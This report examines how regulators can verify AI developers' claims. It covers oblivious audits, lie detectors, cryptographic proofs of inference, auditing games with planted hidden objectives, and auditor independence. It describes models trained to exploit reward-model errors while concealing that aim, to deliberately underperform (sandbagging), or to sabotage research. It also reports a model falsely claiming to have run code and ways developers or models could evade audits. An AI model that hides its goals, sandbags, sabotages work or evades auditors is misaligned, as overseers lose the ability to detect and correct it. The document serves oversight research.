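In the oblivious audit, the developer has to change its answers before the auditor draws the questions. Reducing the gap by 0.01 across all 2,000 candidates, half of them men and half women, takes 10 changes. But the gap among the 400 questions the auditor draws will differ by chance from the gap in the full set. With only 10 changes, the developer has roughly even odds of passing. To be safer, it has to overcorrect, and Godinot and colleagues proved that the following number of changes is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

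changes = (excess gap + √(2 ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ g)) × G

The auditor draws g questions from the G candidates in the smaller group. For a 95% chance of passing, the developer would need to make (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220, changes. The same 20 check questions would then catch the developer about 90% of the time, or 84% if it could recognise one check question in five.

However, the formula is conservative, so fewer changes may be enough. If the lender approves about half of all applicants, a standard estimate of sampling error suggests that 84 changes would give a 95% chance of passing. The figure of 220 also holds only if the tolerance is at least 0.21, because with a smaller tolerance the developer would have to push the gap below zero.

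| Audit and developer's aim | Answers changed | Chance that 20 check questions catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 9.5% |
| Oblivious audit, about even odds of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 9.5% |
| Oblivious audit, 95% chance of passing (estimate) | 84 of 2,000 | 58% |
| Oblivious audit, 95% chance of passing (proven to be enough) | 220 of 2,000 | 90% |

The oblivious audit helps most against a developer that is afraid to fail. If the penalty for failing is small, the developer can make 10 changes and hope for a favourable draw. A regulator can discourage this by increasing the penalty, or by having the auditor retrieve more answers so that luck matters less.

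Retrieving an answer takes little computation. Each retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, which is large enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gigabyte table. Running the model adds more computation, because the developer has to run it on every candidate question, which in the example means five times as many questions as in an ordinary audit.

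Godinot and colleagues also calculated the chance of detection for models trained on real data about credit-card clients, criminal reoffending and hate speech. Each candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. With 20 check questions, the chance of catching a developer that hid racial unfairness in predictions of reoffending rose from 37% to 60%. For unfairness between men and women in the credit-card data, it rose from 9% to 17%, and in the hate-speech data, where one group made up only 8% of the candidates, from 0.6% to 1.1%.

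These chances roughly double because the researchers assumed that the developer hides half of its gap in the ordinary audit but all of it in the oblivious audit. They assumed it would hide the whole gap because it wants an 80% chance of passing the oblivious audit, and in all seven of their comparisons the formula could not guarantee that chance even with the whole gap hidden. A developer that still hid only half would change about the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, and the check questions would catch it about as often.

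The developer also sees all the candidate questions, so it can answer the whole set fairly while still treating its users unfairly. Only the check questions would reveal this. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design, in which the developer runs its model on encrypted questions it cannot read. They consider this too slow for now, and it often requires changes to the model.

### Access, data and computing power

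An auditor might also spot false answers by looking inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this helps compared with asking more questions or using more computing power (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied how many of the audited model's layers each network could access, how many questions it could ask, and how large it was.

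In one experiment, a dishonest developer answered a question by reporting the model's response to a similar case, one on which the model had made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers to serve as the audited models. They measured detection by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of how many questions it asked or how large its network was. Seeing the numerical score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. Seeing the last layer as well added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. For auditors that saw more than the decisions, asking more questions helped up to about 100 per model.

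When the auditor only had to estimate an honest model's fairness gap, asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was large enough to use them. Access to the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions. An auditor that trusts the answers can therefore do well with black-box access and many questions, but one that suspects the answers are manipulated has much more to gain from access to the layers.

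Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had followed instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive, and the auditor's network had to tell which replies were lies. These were the average scores:

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no access to layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, access to the last layer | 0.92 |
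| 3,000 transcripts, access to the last layer | 0.98 |

Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less. On average, a little access helped more than having 30 times as much data, although for one of the four models extra data could make up for the missing access.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its usual answer under pressure, two of the detectors did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the original kind. Auditors normally have to train a detector on lies that they have arranged themselves, so a score of 0.99 on those lies is weak evidence that the detector will catch the ones they are looking for.

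All these experiments assume that the layers the auditor sees are genuine. Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of activity than a single decision, but they did not test a developer that tries to fake the layers.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an identification number, but a developer could put the same number on two different models. A cryptographic commitment is harder to abuse. The developer uses a public formula to turn the model's weights into a short code, which it registers before the audit. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and in practice nobody can find different weights that produce the same code.

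An auditor without the weights also needs evidence that an answer came from the registered model. The developer can supply this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, it would show that the model's weights and code produce that answer to the question asked. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that its version hides the weights and the model's internal activity from the auditor, and can also hide what the user asked.

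These proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Proving a single run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. In the paper's own method, the developer commits to the model's internal activity, which takes only 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the activity along one path through the network, which takes 12 milliseconds to check. But the check covers only part of the calculation, and each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

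*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves time by sampling. The developer commits to the activity at every boundary between sections of the model, and only then learns which sections it must prove. The researchers ran this once on a model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the computation required depends mainly on the size of the model, so one proof can cover many requests with little extra computation. *Sable* (2026) proves the entire calculation exactly, and the auditor doesn't need the weights to check it. But each proof leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the method suits open-weight models.

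A regulator could require proofs for a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a developer secretly uses a different model for 5% of its users' requests. The developer must commit to a log of all its answers, and the auditor then picks 100 at random and demands proofs. The chance that at least one of them comes from the different model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At 388 seconds each, 100 proofs would take about 11 hours for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, and much longer for a frontier model. Users would also need signed receipts for their answers. Otherwise, the developer could leave the different model's answers out of the log.

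Secure hardware is a faster alternative. *NanoZK* takes minutes per proof and leaves live conversation to other methods, including secure hardware. Some chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a code from the program and weights loaded there, then signs a statement that this program produced the answer. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer has to run its model on suitable machines.

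Neither method can show that a model is safe, and both cover only what the statement includes. A proof about the weights leaves out the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation, the filters that block some answers, and the program that decides which model handles a request. A developer could use the registered weights for everyone but add "refuse anything risky" to the auditor's conversations. The regulator would have to require commitments to these parts too, and new commitments after every update.

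Even if the audited and deployed systems match completely, the model could still behave differently for auditors and users, because it may detect a test from the questions alone, as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests. The developer could then prove that auditors and users get the same model, even though users could still get worse answers.

### Which results apply to language models

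The proof that no audit strategy can beat random sampling applies even more strongly to large language models, because they can memorise far more than the classifiers in the experiments and a developer can store an approved answer to each audited question. But the theory assumes that the auditor could catch a changed model by repeating its questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model may refuse a request today and answer it tomorrow.

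This also complicates check questions, since a single unexpected answer proves nothing. The auditor can ask the developer to hold the model's random choices constant, or it can compare how often the model gives a particular response to each source. If the model refuses 90% of requests from the auditor and 85% of the same requests from ordinary accounts, the auditor needs about 350 answers from each source before the difference is twice its standard error. The auditor also has to keep the ordinary accounts secret, or the developer could give them special treatment too.

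With those adjustments, the formula for check questions works for any model, because it depends only on the share of answers that the developer changes. A small set of check questions is likely to catch large deceptions but not small ones. A developer that raises its refusal rate from 80% to 95% by changing 15% of its answers has a 96% chance of being caught by 20 check questions. If the model fails on only one dangerous request in 200, the developer needs to change only 0.5% of its answers, and the chance is 9.5% again. The oblivious audit doesn't raise that chance, because correcting every failure means changing the same share of a larger set. An auditor that wants a 90% chance of catching such a developer needs about 460 check questions.

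The oblivious audit should remain practical even with long answers. A million answers of about 4,000 characters would fill roughly four gigabytes, and each retrieval from a table of that size took 1.6 seconds. Two other problems are more serious. The developer sees every candidate question and can train on all of them, so the auditor cannot reuse them as a held-out test set. The two sides must also agree on the questions beforehand, whereas people who try to break a language model usually choose each message in response to the last reply.

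These methods can show that the evidence for a claim of understanding is genuine. In the earlier example, a developer sealed forecasts of its model's responses to 200 prompts and got 180 right. If the regulator runs the prompts through the developer's service, the developer could change 10 answers to match its forecasts and raise its score to 190. Twenty check questions would catch this about 64% of the time. Proofs would be more reliable, as long as the developer commits to the weights and the forecasts before it sees the prompts. It then could not fit the answers to the forecasts.

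A developer could also fake the recordings of internal activity that a claim about mechanism depends on, for example by supplying recordings in which the supposed refusal signal rises for every dangerous request. The commitments in *Seal, Then Sample* already cover activity at the boundaries between sections of a model, so a similar system could show that recordings came from the registered weights. The auditor would still have to raise and suppress the signal to find out whether it causes the refusals.

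## Exams built from models with planted behaviours

Genuine recordings of a model's internal activity are useful only to someone who can interpret them. A regulator can test that skill by having examiners train a hidden trait into a model, give the model to people who say they can understand models, and compare their report with the planted trait. TrojAI tested detection programs in much the same way. Researchers have since tried this exercise, which they call an auditing game, on people and AI agents who investigate language models.

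### Anthropic's game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams of researchers. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers as a human judge might. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models could make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

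The researchers used the other five errors to check what the model had learned. The model exploited those too, although the only link between the 52 behaviours was the documents' claim that reward models rate them highly. The researchers could therefore be confident that the model had a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

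The four teams knew none of this. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams got the answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The team without the data failed.

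Between them, the teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and wrote the opening of a fake private note for it to continue. In its continuations, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which of the model's internal features responded. One of those features led the team to the training documents about reward models.

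Finding those documents was the key step for all three successful teams, because they could then easily get the full list of errors. Anthropic later found the documents just as well through an ordinary search of the training data using the same sentence, so the best team's success is weak evidence that the tool had extracted anything hidden. The tool did more than a search could in another test, in which the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe only produced more recipes, but the tool showed that some features about reward-model errors were active while the model wrote it. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

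Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a few training documents that explain them. A developer that passed such an exam by searching the training data might have no way to find a fault that nobody had written down.

### How AuditBench compares tools

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that one of its agents uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to compare tools on a much larger set of models.

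AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 traits, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each trait in two ways, with sample conversations that show it or with documents that describe it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess to having it. The models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before that training and about 2% after the stronger method, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

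The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most configurations it had one more tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the results were:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
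| Messages that the model writes in the role of the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, the agent that invents test situations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. On average, tools that used the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were taught from documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it on models given the stronger training. On the hardest models, which were taught from conversations and given the stronger training, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

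A tool that works by itself may therefore not help an investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, agents may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had no helper but could have the model continue plain text, it never did so. Second, agents may follow false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Third, agents may misread good evidence. One model was planted with enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, and Petri's reports described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

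When developers claim to understand a model, they tend to present their tools as evidence. But showing that a tool detects a known trait is weak evidence that the company's staff would find an unknown one. A regulator's exam should therefore cover a whole investigation, from receiving the model to submitting a conclusion.

AuditBench's scoring would be too generous for such an exam. Anyone who had seen the list of 14 traits could submit the same ten for every model without examining it and be correct for 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, which is better than any of the tools. Every model also has a planted trait, so an investigator is never penalised for assuming that a model has one.

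### Clean models and false alarms

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a game at UK AISI that included clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, though some had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart, and later another 80 in which it could also train the models.

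| Stage | Underperforming models caught | Harmless models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 160 hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Next 80 hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin would have given 2.5 correct verdicts on average. After the first stage, the only model the team considered fit for release was one of the two that deliberately underperformed. In the second stage, the team caught that model but cleared the other.

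The harmless models showed that the team was suspicious of nearly everything. Without them, the first result would have been one success out of two, which sounds encouraging. In real use, a team this suspicious would keep safe products off the market, and its warnings about dangerous ones would have little credibility. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get. A regulator could provide that access in an exam because it would own the models.

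Auditors did much better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does similar reviews before real releases used the results to judge the models. He got all five right within two hours. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and the agent left it out when it summarised thousands of them.

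A guesser would get five out of five about 3% of the time, but the researcher also found clear examples of sabotage by all three guilty models, which is better evidence than the score. The main weakness of the result is that these models had no training in hiding their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect deliberately poor work that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) applies the same format to research. A neutral team chose ten research questions and enforced the rules. One researcher carried out projects from start to finish, honestly in some runs and with sabotage in others. Auditors judged each record without knowing which kind of run it came from, and they struggled to catch the sabotage. A developer's evidence that it understands its model is also a record of research,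 so a regulator could use this kind of game to test its own auditors before they assess a developer.

### How a regulator could examine a developer

Suppose a developer says that its methods would reveal any hidden tendency in its model. The regulator could test the claim as follows:

1. The examiners make 20 copies of a model and toss a coin for each. On heads, they train in a hidden trait. On tails, they give the copy a similar amount of harmless training.
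2. They check that the planted traits work and that the models are otherwise normal.
3. The developer gets the weights of all 20 models and a fixed time to investigate. For each model, it states whether there is a planted trait, describes the trait, and forecasts how the model will answer some new prompts.
4. A referee who knows the answers marks the report.

The harmless training is necessary because the developer could otherwise flag any model that differed from the original. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues gave some of their harmless models odd habits.

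Someone who guesses on every model will get 15 or more right with this probability:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 verdicts right. The coin tosses also make it pointless to flag every model, since a developer that did so would pass only if at least 15 tosses came up heads. Because each toss is independent, a developer that works out the first ten models learns nothing about the rest.

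A pass mark of 15 separates strong developers from weak ones fairly well. A developer that judges 90% of such models correctly would pass 99% of the time, one that judges 80% correctly would pass 80% of the time, and one that judges 60% correctly, 13% of the time. With only five models, the regulator would have to require a perfect score to keep the chance of passing by guessing near 3%, and a developer that is right 90% of the time would then fail two times in five.

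A single total can hide a serious weakness. If the coin produced ten planted models and ten clean ones, a developer could miss half of the planted traits and still pass with 15 correct verdicts. The regulator could instead require at least eight correct in each group. A guesser would then pass about 0.3% of the time. However, a developer that is right 80% of the time would fail more often than it passed, so a regulator that wanted to approve such developers would need a lower pass mark or more models.

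Examiners should also grade the developer's description of the planted trait, because a correct yes-or-no verdict shows only that the developer noticed something. In Anthropic's game, "it adds chocolate to recipes" would have been true but would not have predicted any of the other 51 behaviours. "It aims to please reward models" would have predicted them all, including the five that were not part of the training. The examiners could likewise keep some consequences of each trait out of training and ask the developer to forecast them. They should accept only one description per model, since allowing ten would reward developers for listing guesses. Taylor and colleagues also had their referee rate how clearly the team's evidence supported each accusation, and a team could not win without a minimum score.

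Clean models, meaning those with no planted behaviour, will still have some faults. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, a model with no planted sabotage gave a false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. A developer that finds such a fault has done good work, so the referee should try to reproduce any fault reported in a clean model and count it as a false alarm only if the fault isn't there.

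Examiners also have to make sure their own answers are right. If a planted trait hardly ever appears, a developer may be penalised for correctly reporting that the model is clean. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller versions of the AuditBench models before using them, and kept seven that showed their traits clearly enough.

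Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose further checks. The trait should appear when its trigger is present, and only then. The model should keep its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. On unrelated prompts, its reasoning and internal activity should resemble those of the original model. Without this last check, the exam could be too easy to pass, because some kinds of training leave such strong traces that a simple tool can read the trait from them.

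### Does the exam test knowledge of the developer's own model?

Hubinger's objection that auditing games mainly test tools applies to this exam too. A developer could find every planted trait in 20 exam models and still not know why its own product refuses some requests and not others.

The examiners could address part of this by planting traits in copies of the developer's own model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who knows how the model normally behaves should then notice a change. But the developer could also take a shortcut by comparing each copy with the original. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers often uncovered a planted trait just by amplifying the average difference in internal activity between the altered model and the original. That shortcut does not work for the product itself, because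 the developer has no version of it known to be free of hidden traits.

The UK game's rules barred the second team from trying to identify the original models that the exam models came from. A regulator could enforce a similar rule by holding the exam on its own computers and denying the developer's staff access to the original model. They would still remember how their model behaves, which is the knowledge the exam should reward.

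Even with this precaution, the regulator learns more from a failure than from a pass. A developer that cannot find a trait planted by someone else has little basis for saying that its own model contains none. Passing shows that the developer's methods and staff can find traits of a certain kind, but to support a claim about its product, the developer would also need evidence about the product, such as sealed forecasts that beat an outsider's.

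### Are planted traits easier to find than natural ones?

Examiners usually plant a trait with brief training on a single subject, whereas a natural trait develops during long and varied training. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each habit with seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with four interpretability tools.

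The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, and no method consistently produced the habits that were easiest to detect. For a more realistic comparison, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a stage of one model's original training with the habit worked into the data. The resulting models were often harder for the tools to interpret than those made in the usual way, and models that had learned a habit by imitating another model were generally much harder still. They conclude that it is substantially doubtful whether the usual kind of planted model should be used to evaluate interpretability tools.

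But unrealistic training does not always make an exam easier. Wang and colleagues examined models that another group had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. One of these models gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an investigator lost an obvious source of clues. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in models that answer medical questions. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it to one of the tools when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but models with a bias about sex revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability.

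An exam score therefore can't be converted, even roughly, into a chance of finding a natural fault. Planting behaviours with several training methods would at least keep the result from depending on any one of them. The examiners could also include natural traits. Kane and colleagues studied two that other researchers had already documented. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress after several messages, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so.

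Kane and colleagues train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of its adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. When only 5% of the numbers could change, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of their level without the limit. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in Qwen. The method also worked on planted traits, which is some evidence that success on planted traits can carry over to natural ones. But the investigator has to suspect a particular behaviour in advance, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

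Natural traits are also hard to use for clean cases, in which the model must lack the trait, because failing to find a trait does not prove it is absent. If researchers have published a trait, the developer may have read about it. The best natural traits to use are faults that a government's own testers have found and not yet disclosed.

Audits can weaken when a model recognises that it is being tested, and also when it has been prepared for the auditor's method. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) examines the second problem by giving models instructions for deceiving an auditor who uses a particular method.

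### Tools tuned to familiar traits

A developer that expects an exam of this kind can plant traits in its own models and practise on them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Introspection Adapters* that this can work well. They made hundreds of models with known traits and used them to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own trait. With the add-on, an investigating agent succeeded in 59% of its attempts on AuditBench, although the add-on's training had not included AuditBench's models.

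A second experiment, with a smaller model from Alibaba, shows the limits of such practice. After training on seven categories of trait, the add-on correctly described 64.4% of new traits from those categories. On AuditBench, whose traits were of other kinds, its success rate levelled off at about 10.0%. A regulator that kept testing with the same seven categories would see only the higher figure and might overestimate the developer's ability to find other kinds of trait.

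The add-on also tended to report a false trait, usually one from its own training, when a model had none of the traits the add-on had learned to report. This matters little on AuditBench, because every model has a trait and the agent gets ten guesses. But it could cause the developer to fail an exam in which half the models have no planted trait.

Results on a published set of models can also improve quickly. In the original AuditBench experiments, steering models towards honesty made the agent less successful. About two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a different steering method on the half of the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, and reported success rates of 83–91%, compared with 42–44% without steering. The new method may well be a real advance, but a regulator that used AuditBench's 56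 models for its exam could not tell a better method from one that had been adjusted until it worked on those models.

Each exam should therefore include at least one new kind of trait, and the examiners should vary how they plant it. If earlier exams were about flattery and political bias, the next might include a model that gives worse advice late in a conversation. The examiners can reuse some familiar kinds for comparison and score them separately. A developer that finds nine in ten familiar traits but only one in ten new ones has prepared well for the exam, but its score on the new traits is the better guide to what it would miss in its own model.

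## Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, agree on a scope that avoids its model's weak points, or remove the worst findings before publication. Any of these can make an audit fail even when its tests are technically sound. The best evidence on how much it matters who hires the auditor comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

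Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with many of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

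The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They picked about half at random for a new system:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
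4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of those too, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75–100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

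The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new one, so the drop was not due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases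 where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no re-checks, and one who wanted the factory to rehire it would still have a reason to be lenient without random assignment. Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong.

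### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But they believe the same conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, and they knew of no audit market where they didn't. An AI regulator can also learn from Gujarat's old system, where qualifications, rotation and the threat of a ban did not produce honest reports while factories hired their own auditors.

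Re-checks would work better for some claims about AI models than for others. Two auditors who measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests should get similar results, just as two engineers who sample the same chimney should. But Mahale found that defensible methods of locating a circuit led to different claims in 73% of pairs. If two auditors disagreed about a mechanism, the regulator could not infer that either had been careless or dishonest. It would do better to re-check work that has a definite answer, such as the scoring of sealed forecasts or the verdicts on models with planted behaviours.

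The small number of leading developers also changes the arithmetic. One Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 factories a year. If it falsified its readings at all of them, and each factory had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check was:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

An auditor with a single AI developer as its client would face only the one-in-five chance of a re-check. But a regulator overseeing only half a dozen developers could re-check every audit.

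Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI audits. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and some may hope for other business from its developer. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need this time, but longer assignments would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the company.

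Gujarat's new system did not stop factories from skipping audits, and choosing auditors well does not help if companies can keep them out. Each year, under both the old and new systems, between a quarter and just over a third of the factories filed no audit, although the regulator could close them for it. Some claimed to be exempt.

### The rules in December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors but leaves the hiring to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that they work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board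 receives everyone's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In early December, the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the audits have no completion deadline. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for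 the minimum standards, so an auditor that starts promptly may have to judge controls against standards that its client is still writing.

Audit firms have called for stricter rules about who can do this work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work.

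Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is self-interested, but the prices in Gujarat support it. The Gujarat evidence also suggests that Desai's proposals might not be enough, since the state already had qualifications for auditors and threatened to ban dishonest ones. Independent review is the most promising of her proposals because it resembles the re-checks, but a developer could still choose the most lenient qualified firm.

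California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break it by claiming to understand a dangerous model when it does not, though the state would need some way to show that the claim was false.

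The EU AI Act gives more control to a public body, the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The details here and in the table come from the original 2024 text, which the EU amended in 2026.

| | White House accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act (2024 text) |
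|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The Commission, for its own evaluations |
| What access does the auditor get? | None specified | None guaranteed | The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code |
| Does any duty concern understanding? | No, only monitoring of capabilities and alignment | No, but misleading claims about catastrophic risk are illegal | Partly, through documentation |
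| What is the penalty? | None | Up to $1 million per violation | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

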